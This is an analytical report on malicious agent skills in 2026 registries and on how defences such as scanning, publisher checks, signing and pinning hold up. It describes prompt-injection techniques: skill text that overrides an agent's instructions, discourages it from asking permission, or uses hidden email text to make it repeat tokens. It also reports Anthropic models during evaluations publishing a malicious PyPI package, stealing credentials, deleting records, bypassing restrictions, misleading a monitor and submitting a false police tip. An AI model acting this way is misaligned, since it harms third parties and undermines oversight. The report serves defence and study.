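1. **Static screening.** Software searched every instruction file and script for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading credentials, sending data out, or downloading and running outside code. Because manipulative prose comes in endless wordings, a language model (GPT-5.2) also read the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4%.
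2. **Sandbox runs.** Each candidate ran in an isolated container stocked with fake keys as bait, while monitoring tools recorded its file and network activity. The researchers triggered each skill several times with varied requests and stopped after 60 seconds. They flagged 762 skills for such things as sending out the bait, contacting a server that the documentation didn't mention, or trying to gain administrator rights.
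3. **Human review.** Two of the researchers independently examined the code and logs of all 762. A skill counted as malicious only if both rated it at least probably so.

The reviewers confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of the total, with 136 from skillsmp.com and 21 from skills.rest. Most of the 605 they rejected as not malicious were legitimate tools that do sensitive work, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defences.

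Liu and colleagues then labelled 632 issues in the 157 skills. They call these vulnerabilities, though many are attack techniques and not flaws in the usual sense. The most common were downloading and running outside code (159), steering the agent's behaviour (119), collecting credentials (112) and sending data to an outside server (86). The average skill had about four issues, and 80.3% had at least three. Liu and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of intent, because an honest author might leave one careless line in a skill but is unlikely to accidentally write one that collects credentials, sends them away and discourages the agent from mentioning it.

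The most quoted finding is that 84.2% of the issues (532 of 632) were in SKILL.md, the instruction file, against 8.5% in scripts. A scanner that checks only scripts would therefore miss most of what Liu and colleagues found. Only 209 of the 632 issues, about a third, were of the kinds that work on the agent through language, so at least 323 of the 532 in SKILL.md must have been something else, such as a command to download and run a program. The 84.2% figure therefore doesn't show that most of the attacks worked by persuading the agent, or that the agent did most of the stealing.

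Liu and colleagues found undisclosed behaviour, which a skill's description gives no reason to expect, in 115 of the 157 skills (73.2%). Nearly half of these behaviours were connections to servers that the documentation didn't mention. In one case, somebody had copied a legitimate presentation skill almost word for word and added three lines that made the agent run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files. Comparing a skill's behaviour with its description therefore looks like a good test, and Liu and colleagues recommend it above all others.

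The paper also reports that concealment rises with an attacker's sophistication. It defines a basic skill as one without undisclosed behaviour and an advanced skill as one with it, so the rates of concealment are necessarily 0% for basic skills and 100% for advanced ones.

A single actor had published 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%), each posing as a tool for a different well-known brand. These skills shared 26 identical lines, including assurances that the user's credentials would never be transmitted, but their set-up step fetched and ran code from an outside server. This actor accounts for 370 of the 632 issues, so any average over the whole collection largely reflects one template.

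### Data thieves and agent hijackers

Liu and colleagues divide malicious skills into two types. "Data Thieves" run code from a remote server, usually to collect credentials and send them out. "Agent Hijackers" control the agent by overriding its instructions. Liu and colleagues separate the two types because the two techniques rarely occur together.

| | Overrides the agent's instructions | Does not override them |
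|---|---|---|
| Runs remote code | 8 | 110 |
| Does not run remote code | 16 | 23 |

Of the skills that run remote code, 7% also override the agent's instructions, compared with 41% of the rest. The paper summarises the table with an odds ratio of 0.11 (the raw counts give 0.10). This means that the odds of an override are roughly a tenth as high among skills that run remote code (8 to 110) as among the others (16 to 23). A ratio of 1 would mean no association between the two techniques.

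The pattern fits how the two attacks work, since an attacker whose program does the stealing has less need to take over the agent, while one without a program has to rely on the agent for everything. Liu and colleagues conclude that registries need to both monitor code execution and check written instructions, because monitoring alone would miss skills that hijack the agent and checking instructions alone would miss skills that steal with their own code.

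The split may be less sharp than the 0.11 figure indicates. The statistical test treats the 85 copies of one template as 85 independent choices by attackers. The sample also contains only skills that qualified as malicious, and a skill needs at least one bad feature to qualify. A skill without remote code is therefore more likely to have some other bad feature, which would produce a negative relation even if attackers picked their techniques at random.

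The category of overriding instructions is also narrow. It excludes softer steering, such as coercive wording that discourages the agent from asking permission, which is a separate and much more common category. When Liu and colleagues group techniques by stage of attack, 82 of the 157 skills combine running code with some form of interference, mostly overriding or steering the agent. That is closer to Snyk's finding that 91% of malicious skills use code and prompt injection together. A typical data-stealing skill manipulates the agent but seldom tells it to drop its existing instructions.

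### How far to trust the 157

A sixty-second sandbox run can miss malware. A skill may wait for a certain date, act only on a company's real servers, or need several sessions to complete its attack, and some malware stays inactive when it detects a sandbox. Liu and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound. To estimate how many they had missed, two researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates that the process hadn't confirmed. They classed 93.2% as containing dormant triggers, 4.9% as legitimate security tools and 1.9% as attacks that the sandbox had missed.

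The 93.2%, which would add more than 3,800 malicious skills to the 157, shouldn't be taken literally. The three classes add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a harmless skill that happened to match a pattern, even though the paper says that reading an environment variable may be routine configuration. The figure also conflicts with the human review. If most of the 605 rejected skills were benign tools, there were more than 300 of those, but 4.9% of 4,130 is only about 200. Some dormant malware probably got through, but the sample can't be used to estimate how much.

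The opposite worry is that some of the 157 are innocent. Liu and colleagues report a precision of 99.6%, precision being the share of skills labelled malicious that really are. They tested the method on 150 malicious and 150 benign skills, in five groups of 60, and report an average of 0.6 false positives per group. These figures don't fit together. A group has about 30 malicious skills, so even if the method caught every one, its precision would be

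30 / (30 + 0.6) = 98.0%.

The published number matches 150 / (150 + 0.6), which combines the total number of malicious skills in all five groups with the average number of false positives in one group. The reviewers' stated agreement of 94.5% is also inconsistent with the number of disagreements reported. It would mean about 42 disagreements over 762 skills, but the paper mentions nine.

The choice of test cases matters more than a slip of less than two percentage points. The malicious half came from the 157 skills the method had already confirmed, and the benign half came from skills where static screening had found nothing. The test did not include the password managers and security tools that might confuse the method.

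Liu and colleagues also cite the registries' response as outside validation. They reported all 157 skills, and the maintainers had removed 147 by the time the paper was submitted and removed the rest later. The removals show that the maintainers found the reports credible. They are weak evidence that the maintainers independently reached the same verdict, because they were acting on the researchers' evidence and a registry loses very little by delisting a stranger's skill.

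Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide a better check in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. They reviewed Liu and colleagues' 157 skills by hand, asking whether each was designed to compromise its user. They confirmed 95 as malicious and relabelled 34 as benign. The other 28 were either risky but well meant, or suspicious without clear evidence of intent. Different criteria may explain some of the 28, but both teams required intent, so they genuinely disagree about the 34. Liu and colleagues had the advantage of watching the skills run. Even so, the second team rejected or doubted about two in five of the skills, which is hard to reconcile with a precision anywhere near 99%.

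The techniques the paper describes are real whichever count is right, but its percentages are less certain because they all depend on which skills are included. The percentages also cover only two registries in January 2026 and exclude ClawHub, where the best-known campaigns took place.

### What is new compared with malicious packages

Attackers have long planted malicious packages in the registries where programmers get ready-made code, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. VirusTotal sees the abuse of skills as "old ideas" in a new delivery mechanism and "a supply-chain story", meaning an attack that arrives through a component someone else made. Snyk says that attackers publish skills under names that resemble popular ones, as they did with packages, and that a skill's set-up section serves the same purpose as a package's installation script.

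Guo and colleagues found a calculator skill with almost the same remote-access code as an older PyPI package, apart from the attacker's address. They also classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, of which 607 (86.3%) relied on a false prerequisite, much like the skills that spread Atomic Stealer. Only 12 (1.7%) did something that has no counterpart in packages, such as rewriting the agent's goals or identity. However, two accounts had published 81% of the 703 skills, so these percentages mostly reflect the habits of a few attackers.

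A malicious package usually acts when someone installs it or a program loads it, whereas a malicious skill acts while the agent is busy with a job, when reading a token or installing a helper seems natural. The agent may also run commands written in a skill's documentation, which in a package would do nothing until a person typed them. Li, Guo and colleagues found between 6.6 and 22.8 times as many risky installation commands in SKILL.md files as in installers, though they studied careless authors, not malicious ones.

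Liu and colleagues emphasize this second difference most. They argue that an instruction not to ask the user's permission would alarm a human programmer, but an agent may simply follow it. The difference also means that an attacker needs no programming skill, and they compare the effort to writing a phishing email. A few of their cases used the agent's own features against its user. One sent all of the agent's requests to its model through an outsider's server, which exposed every prompt and document in them.

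Some of the claimed differences between skills and traditional packages are weaker. A package normally runs with the rights of whoever installs it, although Snyk says that packages run in isolation while skills get the agent's full permissions. A package can also spare the attacker the work of breaking in, as Liu and colleagues say skills do. The PyPI package that Guo and colleagues describe opened its remote connection from its installation script. An agent adds a collection of accounts that are already logged in, and the size of that collection depends on the configuration.

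Snyk reports that all malicious skills contain malicious code, while VirusTotal found that 62% contain none. Much of the gap is probably because Snyk counts harmful commands written into the instruction file as malicious code.

Both views are right, but about different carriers. When a script or a downloaded program does the stealing, only the skill that delivers it is new, and the precautions that programmers take with packages still apply: fixing the version, reading the changes, and running the code where it can't reach anything valuable. When the agent itself reads the credentials and sends them out, there may be no program to inspect. Such attacks are still the rarer kind in the published collections, and Liu and colleagues' 16 pure hijackers are about a tenth of their set. As the email skill shows, such an attack can need only a few sentences and an agent with permission to send mail.

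## Why a skill's origin is hard to trust

Few users read every file in a skill before they install it. Most rely on its provenance, so they need to check who published it, whether it really comes from the project it is named after, whether its install counts and stars are reliable, and whether anyone has changed it since it was reviewed. In 2026, each of these checks failed on a public registry or in a major agent. Most of the figures come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and few are counts of victims.

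### Publishers nobody knew

The first large case became public on 1 February 2026, when the security company Koi (2026) published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Its researcher Oren Yomtov did the audit with his own OpenClaw agent and checked each finding himself. They identified 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The ClawHavoc skills used false prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer on Macs and a keylogging trojan on Windows. About a third of the malicious skills posed as cryptocurrency tools. Another 29 had names that someone might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own command-line program.

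ClawHub's operators had almost no way of knowing who was behind these skills. The Hacker News reported at the time that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could upload one. GitHub accounts are free, so the rule delayed an attacker by a week at most.

In *ClawHavoc*, Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese antivirus company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts released 386 more, 354 of them from one account. By 5 February, Antiy CERT had counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts. Two accounts had published 90% of them, one with 677 and the other with 390.

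The counts differ partly because Koi looked at the skills on ClawHub at one moment, while Antiy CERT went through the registry's history, including packages that moderators had already removed. The attack was also growing. OpenSourceMalware (2026), which tracked the same wave, updated its report on two successive days as the number of skills rose. Koi raised its own count to 824 on 16 February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. That is still below Antiy CERT's earlier figure, so the two companies probably also used different criteria.

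None of these numbers measures how many people the campaign harmed. Antiy CERT found 60 packages from one account still available, with 14,285 downloads in total, but a download could lead to infection only if the victim, or the victim's agent, also installed the supposed prerequisite.

An account that publishes hundreds of skills within days should be easy to notice. A limit on uploads from new accounts would have stopped it, or at least forced the attacker to manage many more accounts. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, instead added a way to report skills. Each signed-in user could have up to 20 active reports, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that more than three users had reported.

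Hiding a skill after four user reports suits a registry with a few bad skills. Hiding 677 of them takes at least 2,708 reports, which would require 136 users to each use all 20 of their allowed reports. The rule also lets any four users hide an honest competitor's skill, at least until a moderator looks. Antiy CERT called the measure necessary but far from sufficient, and recommended automated analysis backed by a dedicated response team, as in phone app stores. Manual review alone was becoming unrealistic, since Snyk found that daily submissions had risen from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 by early February.

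### Copies of real projects

A copy of a well-known project can attract users more easily than a skill from an unknown author, because people already search for the project's name. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign that exploited this against users of Paperclip and Browser Use, two popular AI tools. On 2 July 2026, someone registered a web address and a GitHub organisation with names very close to Paperclip's, then copied the whole Paperclip repository into the new organisation.

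By 5 July, the copied skills were on the skills.sh registry, which Vercel runs. They were identical to the originals at that point. A reviewer who read every word would have found nothing wrong, because the only false thing about them was the owner.

The TrojanPony campaign, which the security company AIR disclosed on 26 November, also used copies. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), an attacker had been publishing supposedly improved copies of popular skills such as ponytail since July. The copies installed a Windows trojan, MopsStealer, which could then download more components to steal credentials. Like the weather tool on ClawHub, they still worked as advertised.

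AIR counted 487 public repositories that still carried the malware, but most news readers would misunderstand that figure, because it doesn't mean 487 poisoned skills. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), breaks it down:

- 413 surviving forks of the malicious skills (a fork is a copy of a repository under another account)
- 51 repositories connected with a fake PC version of the game Grand Theft Auto VI
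- 20 legitimate repositories that the attacker had broken into
- 3 fraudulent AI desktop apps

The 20 legitimate repositories all belonged to one developer, and one had 3,300 stars. The attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add the malware. A check on the publisher would have passed because the account, the project and its history were genuine. Such a check can confirm which account made a change, but not whether its owner was using it.

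One of the malicious skills was still on skills.sh on 26 November, and its page showed three independent security audits, all marked as passed. Scanners that search for similar warning signs are likely to miss the same things, so the second and third passes may add very little evidence that the skill is safe. According to IT之家, nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal, so a user who looked them up there would have found no warning.

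Copying of this kind isn't confined to a few brands. *AgentBaiting* (2026), from the security vendor Island, reports about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories in an operation called FakeGit. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers, and these appeared more than 600 times in public registries and catalogues. Island also reports 14 million downloads, but that figure covers the whole operation, not just AI add-ons. The 600 listings are more relevant, because a user who finds the same add-on in several catalogues may trust it more, even though the catalogues may all have copied the same unreviewed repository.

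### Install counts and stars

By 2 August, the install counters of the copied Paperclip skills added up to more than 1.7 million. Zenity Labs warns that this is not a count of people, and the number of victims is unknown. Many of the skills referred to one another and had been in the same repository, so the total could include one user several times. Some of the installs also came before the skills turned malicious.

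The counters still helped the attacker. One of the skills showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after the attacker created the repository. On 11 July, the leading skill was eighth on the registry's 24-hour trending list. A visitor deciding between the real Paperclip skill and the copy could reasonably have taken that ranking as a recommendation.

The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI that stole credentials. Outside researchers identified the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The malicious skills stayed up for about three weeks, even though they sent stolen data to the same address as the packages. A public malware database had an entry for the first package from 13 July, so a registry that compared its skills with such entries might have found the connection. Zenity Labs found the malicious skills on 1 August, while testing a large batch of skills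 for a conference talk.

Popularity doesn't seem to have attracted much scrutiny in other cases. Zenity (2026) mentions another malicious skill that went undetected for several months while it passed 250,000 installs and entered the top 150 of a popular registry. A later user can't tell from an install count whether any of the people or agents who ran the install command read the skill first.

GitHub stars are even weaker evidence, because people can star a project without installing it. Five of the TrojanPony repositories had 2,482 stars in total, and researchers suspected that someone had inflated the numbers to make the projects look credible.

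### Changes after review

Even an honest review of a genuine component applies only to the version that the reviewer saw. On 6 July, the attacker behind the copied Paperclip skills added malicious code elsewhere in the repository but left the skills alone. On 11 July, the attacker added a harmful set-up guide, and the skills referred agents to it whenever they needed to install Paperclip. The skills kept their names, listings and the installs they had gained while they were harmless. Someone who reread only the main instruction files might still have missed the harmful step, because it was in the guide.

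AIR had shown in June 2026 that an attacker doesn't need to change the skill. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, AIR built a skill with no malicious code of its own that sent agents to an outside web page. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. AIR could then rewrite the page, and agents that used the skill would read the new version. The company used a harmless payload, distributed the skill through a popular marketplace and advertised it on Instagram. It says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

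The figure of 26,000 comes from AIR alone, and The Hacker News (2026) advised readers to be sceptical because AIR was launching a marketplace for managed skills and promoted it at the end of its report. Press accounts in June said only that the skill had reached the agents, but in September AIR wrote in *Plugin4Shell* that it had "seized control of over 26,000 agents". "Reached" is the safer word, since the demonstration was harmless. The weakness doesn't depend on the number, because any scan that looks only at a skill's own files will miss later edits to a page outside them.

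An attacker can also take over a skill that someone else wrote. Registries often list a skill by the address of its repository, so whoever controls the address controls the skill. If a developer abandons the address, a stranger may be able to claim it. AIR calls this "SkillJacking" and reports that it affected 925 skills already in use and 134,000 agents. AIR is the only source for these totals, as it is for the June demonstration.

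Documentation can create the same opening even if no repository changes hands. Agents read set-up guides and reference pages and may visit the sites or install the packages named there. If nobody owns one of those addresses or names, the first person to register it decides what the agent receives. An honest writer can cause this by mistyping a name or by naming a site that later lapses. Zenity's findings in August suggest that attackers prepare names in advance. Its researchers followed a package name in one malicious skill and found hundreds of similar names that someone had reserved and left empty.

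The usual protection against unwanted changes is pinning. A marketplace reviews one version of a plugin and records its commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code. Agents should then install only that snapshot, even if the author later changes the plugin. Plugin4Shell, the flaw that AIR disclosed on 17 September, broke this protection in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned version but did not check that the installed code matched it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make an agent install other code without the user clicking on anything, and the agent would still report a clean installation of the reviewed version.

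Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes by 21 September. Microsoft had not, and Google did not plan to because it was retiring Gemini CLI. The two fixes are good evidence that the flaw was real, but no one outside AIR can offer evidence as good for its figures on skills. The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline are agents that had the flaw, and far fewer may have been attacked.

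An attack also required control of a plugin's repository, which an attacker can gain with a stolen token. The TrojanPony attacker took control of 20 legitimate repositories this way.

### What would have stopped these attacks

Registries and agent developers have several possible replies, and each works against different attacks.

| Attack | Scan before listing | Check on the publisher | Signature | Verified pin |
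|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc | Probably most of it | Yes, with a real identity check or a limit on uploads | No | No |
| Copied Paperclip skills | No, the files were clean | Yes, by comparing the owner with the original project's | Only if users knew whose signature to expect | Yes, for users who had pinned the clean version |
| TrojanPony's copied skills | No, one passed three audits | Yes, by the same comparison | Only if users knew whose signature to expect | No, the pinned version would be malicious |
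| TrojanPony's hijacked repositories | Possibly, if repeated after each change | No, the publisher was genuine | Yes, if the attacker lacked the signing key | Yes, for versions pinned before the break-in |
| The editable web page | No | Probably not | No | No |
| Plugin4Shell | No, the reviewed version was clean | Not reliably | Yes, if the reviewer signed and the agent checked | Yes |

Scanners are most likely to catch campaigns like ClawHavoc, where hundreds of skills used nearly the same tactics and one known example can help identify the rest. But even a perfect scanner can check only what exists when it runs. Scanning again after every change would have given skills.sh a chance to catch the Paperclip copies on 11 July.

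Zenity's free service, AI Total, runs each skill with a live agent in a sandbox that contains fake credentials. This can reveal what a skill downloads during the test, but the same address could supply something different later. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that Zenity sells agent security, so the remedy it recommends also serves as advertising.

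Users who look for a scanner on a registry must also judge whether to trust the scanner. Koi found fake security-scanning skills among the malicious ones on ClawHub, and Koi's own checking tool, Clawdex, is also a ClawHub skill.

**Removal.** Vercel and GitHub removed the Paperclip copies within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report, but the skills had been malicious for three weeks. Removing a listing doesn't delete the skill from anyone's computer, so users had to do that themselves. Copies in other repositories can also survive, as the 413 TrojanPony forks did after the original account had gone. ClawHub's clean-up in February was incomplete, and eight of the malicious skills Snyk had identified were still available when Snyk published its findings.

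Removal also doesn't invalidate credentials that an attacker already has. AIR advised TrojanPony's victims to reinstall their computer's operating system and use a clean device to replace every credential the computer had held.

**Publisher checks.** The most useful check for copies may simply be whether a skill called Paperclip, for example, comes from Paperclip's own organisation. A registry can check this without knowing the author's legal name. If the organisation is different, the registry could label the skill as a copy and link to the original. A label seems better than a ban because honest forks are a normal part of open-source work.

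Stricter identity checks would make bulk accounts like those in ClawHavoc harder to create, but they would also discourage some of the hobbyists who write useful skills. The checks would not stop an attacker who steals a verified publisher's login.

**Signing.** A publisher can digitally sign a set of files with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the files were signed with that private key and haven't changed since. A valid signature doesn't show that the files are safe, because an attacker can sign malware with their own key. Signing would help users of a copied skill only if their agent already had the original project's key and rejected files signed with any other.

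A valid signature on one file also doesn't show that the files next to it are safe. In the TrojanPony kit, a genuine, correctly signed program from an unrelated developer loaded the attacker's code.

Signing keys also need protection. In the hijacked repositories, the TrojanPony attacker added an automated job that sent out the project's stored secrets. If those secrets had included a signing key, the attacker could have signed the malicious version.

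The Paperclip attacker exposed a related weakness on PyPI by publishing one of the malicious packages through an authenticated connection from a public GitHub repository. That connection would normally reassure a careful user, but the repository's source code was a decoy, and the package came from a file the attacker had uploaded separately. The connection showed which repository had sent the package, but not that the visible code had produced it.

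**Verified pinning.** The remedy for Plugin4Shell is short. If H is the function that turns a set of files into its identifying string, the agent should go ahead only if

H(installed files) = H(reviewed files).

The marketplace had supplied the value on the right, and the agents used it to request the code but never calculated the value on the left. Constantin describes the fix as a single line. It has to be in the agent because a marketplace can't check what arrives on the user's machine. AIR says marketplaces could block one form of the attack by restricting where authors host plugins, but this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI.

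Even when it works, pinning also keeps legitimate fixes from users until somebody reviews the next version, which may take a while at a registry that receives hundreds of submissions a day. If reviewers respond to the backlog by approving updates without reading them, pinning ensures only that everyone gets the same unread code.

A pin also covers only the files that the agent installs. Red Hat (2026) gives the example of a plugin that connects to a remote MCP server. The server's operator can change what it returns without any review, while the plugin's files stay the same. The web page in AIR's June demonstration escaped review in the same way. For components like these, The Hacker News recommends examining whatever a skill points to and assuming that any outside instruction runs with the agent's full access. A registry could also require skills to include all their instructions, so that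 a review and a pin would cover them. That would work for a set-up guide but not for a skill meant to fetch live information, where the main protection is to limit what the agent can reach.

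## Credential leaks and damage without a malicious author

Pinned versions, signatures and publisher checks guard against people who mean harm. They don't help when a genuine, well-meaning author leaves a line in a skill that prints the user's login tokens, or when an agent breaks into a stranger's server during a job. The careless line stays in the skill until somebody edits it, whereas the agent's conduct can change from one run to the next even when none of the files contains a mistake.

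### Careless skills

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often skills leak credentials. The team, which shares several members with Liu and colleagues, studied a random tenth (17,022) of the 170,226 skills listed in February 2026 on SkillsMP, the larger of the two registries Liu and colleagues had studied. They counted a leak whenever a skill exposed a credential to a recipient or channel that its stated function neither declared nor required. This definition is broad because it includes cases where nobody received the credential.

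Software first searched each skill's prose and code for signs of credentials, then checked whether the skill did anything risky with them, such as printing, saving or sending them. That left 3,156 skills. The researchers ran each one under Claude Code in a container with fake credentials, three times with an ordinary request and three times with hostile text planted in something the skill would read, such as a web page. They kept a skill for review if it leaked credentials in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the hostile ones. Three researchers then compared the behaviour of the remaining 1,427 skills with their documentation.

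| When the fake credentials got out | Benign | Negligent | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably only with hostile text | 0 | 237 | 0 |
| In ordinary use and with hostile text | 0 | 19 | 72 |
| In ordinary use only | 907 | 181 | 11 |
| Total | 907 | 437 | 83 |

About 3% of the sample, or 520 skills, leaked credentials improperly, and negligent skills outnumbered malicious ones by five to one. But more than half of the negligent skills leaked reliably only when the researchers attacked them, so that kind of carelessness harms a user only if an attacker exploits it.

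The table is also hard to reconcile with the study's claim that 89.6% of the 520 skills leak during normal execution. Only 283 of the skills (54%) leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs.

The reviewers found the cases in the bottom row hardest to judge. A skill that posts to an online service has to send that service a credential, and in a sandbox this looks the same as theft. The reviewers judged a skill benign if its documentation declared the transmission and its job required it. For the rest, they read the code and documentation to decide between carelessness and malice. They agreed well (0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but Chen and colleagues concede that judging intent is inherently subjective. They automatically labelled all 237 skills in the top row negligent, although an author could leave such a weakness on purpose.

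The negligent skills contained 1,371 separate issues, of four kinds:

| Leak pattern | Issues | Skills | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials printed in output | 1,007 | 352 | A debugging line that the author forgot to delete |
| Credentials written into the skill itself | 249 | 107 | The author's own key in the published code |
| Credentials passed insecurely | 110 | 77 | A password typed as part of a command, where other programs can see it |
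| Credentials in leftover files | 5 | 5 | A private key saved in a temporary folder that every user of the computer can read |

In the second pattern, the author is the first victim. One web-scraping skill attached its author's logged-in browser session to every request, so everyone who installed it could use that session, whereas an infostealer sends its victims' credentials to an attacker.

Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in the development history of 72% of the cases with built-in credentials, and suggest that coding assistants are spreading the practice. They may be right, but the study doesn't give the corresponding share for skills without leaks. If most skill authors use AI, the figure could be this high even if assistants don't make built-in credentials more common.

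### How a printed token gets out

Of the 352 skills that printed credentials, one connected an agent to Google Workspace, which includes mail, calendars and documents. Its script printed both of the tokens that the skill receives when a user logs in. The access token opens the account for a short time, and the refresh token is used to get a new access token when the old one expires.

Chen and colleagues attribute most such lines to debugging. A developer prints a value to check that the login worked, then publishes the skill without removing the line. In an ordinary program this is untidy but often harmless, because the text appears in a window that only the user sees.

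With an agent, however, the printed tokens go into the context window along with the rest of the script's output. If the model runs on a company's servers, as most do, the tokens also leave the user's machine.

Nobody has stolen the tokens yet, but the agent might next read an email containing a hidden request to repeat them. The model can do so without opening the file where they are stored, so blocking the agent's access to that file gives no protection. Chen and colleagues confirmed the Google Workspace leak in their sandbox by planting hostile text this way. A thief with the refresh token could keep using the account until someone revoked the token.

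The author can fix the skill by deleting one line. Chen and colleagues also want harnesses to strip recognisable credentials from a script's output before the model receives it. That seems the better remedy because it doesn't depend on hundreds of authors finding their own mistakes. However, a filter will miss any credential in a format it isn't built to detect.

After the study, the researchers reported all 520 skills to SkillsMP. Its maintainers began acting within 48 hours and removed the 83 malicious ones. Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with built-in credentials, which would be 98 of the 107 skills, although the paper elsewhere describes all 107 repositories as cleaned. The paper gives no fix rate for the far more common printing problem.

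More than 50 forks still contained credentials that the original authors had deleted, so an author who has published a key has to delete it and also revoke it with the service that issued it.

### Agents that broke into real systems

The most detailed accounts of harm from an agent's own conduct are Anthropic's reports on its own models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases on 30 July. Anthropic added a fourth, from January, in a longer assessment published on 9 September. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

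All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack, and the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic's released products have.

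In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 found a document in the exercise with instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and, after a long effort to obtain an account, published it on the real PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude obtained credentials from that system and used them to access the company's database.

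Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. Over four runs, it took credentials and customer records and deleted some records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Its stopping was partly luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the transcript. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

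In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up, because the models had been told they were offline and arguably had reasonable grounds for treating what they found as simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation, admitting that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It now also blames the models for "biased reasoning", meaning that they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

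The evidence for the revised view is fairly strong in the case of Mythos 5. Anthropic edited what the model could see and re-ran it from points in the transcript. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Early in the original run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay".

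### Concealment and what Anthropic changed

Anthropic concluded that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions and had no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The credential-stealing skills, by contrast, typically hide the theft from the user.

Some findings still suggest that Mythos 5 was less than candid. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see the answer. Measurements of its internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. Its repeated claim that everything was simulated also misled a new monitoring system Anthropic tried on the transcript. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to the transcripts and staff for a separate investigation, which is sensible because Anthropic is judging the honesty of its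 own product.

Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes its response more fully. The response includes closer monitoring, better-isolated test environments and conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards. Anthropic also added tests that resemble the incidents. In one, a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

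Anthropic thinks isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But a misconfigured network can't fully explain this kind of behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

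### Websites, forms and a gym class

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October were much milder, but most of them didn't involve any instruction to attack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
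- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using outside services to avoid the limits of Claude's own web-reading tool

Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic withheld the names and many details, partly at the request of the organisations concerned, and rated the real-world impact as minimal.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form as though it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. In a separate case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should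 have stopped just before submitting them.

Anthropic describes most of these behaviours as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. This fits the case of the data behind a fee better than that of the police form, where the model doesn't seem to have met any obstacle. The problem there was more likely that the task let the model act on real websites with no rule about which ones. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely and has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

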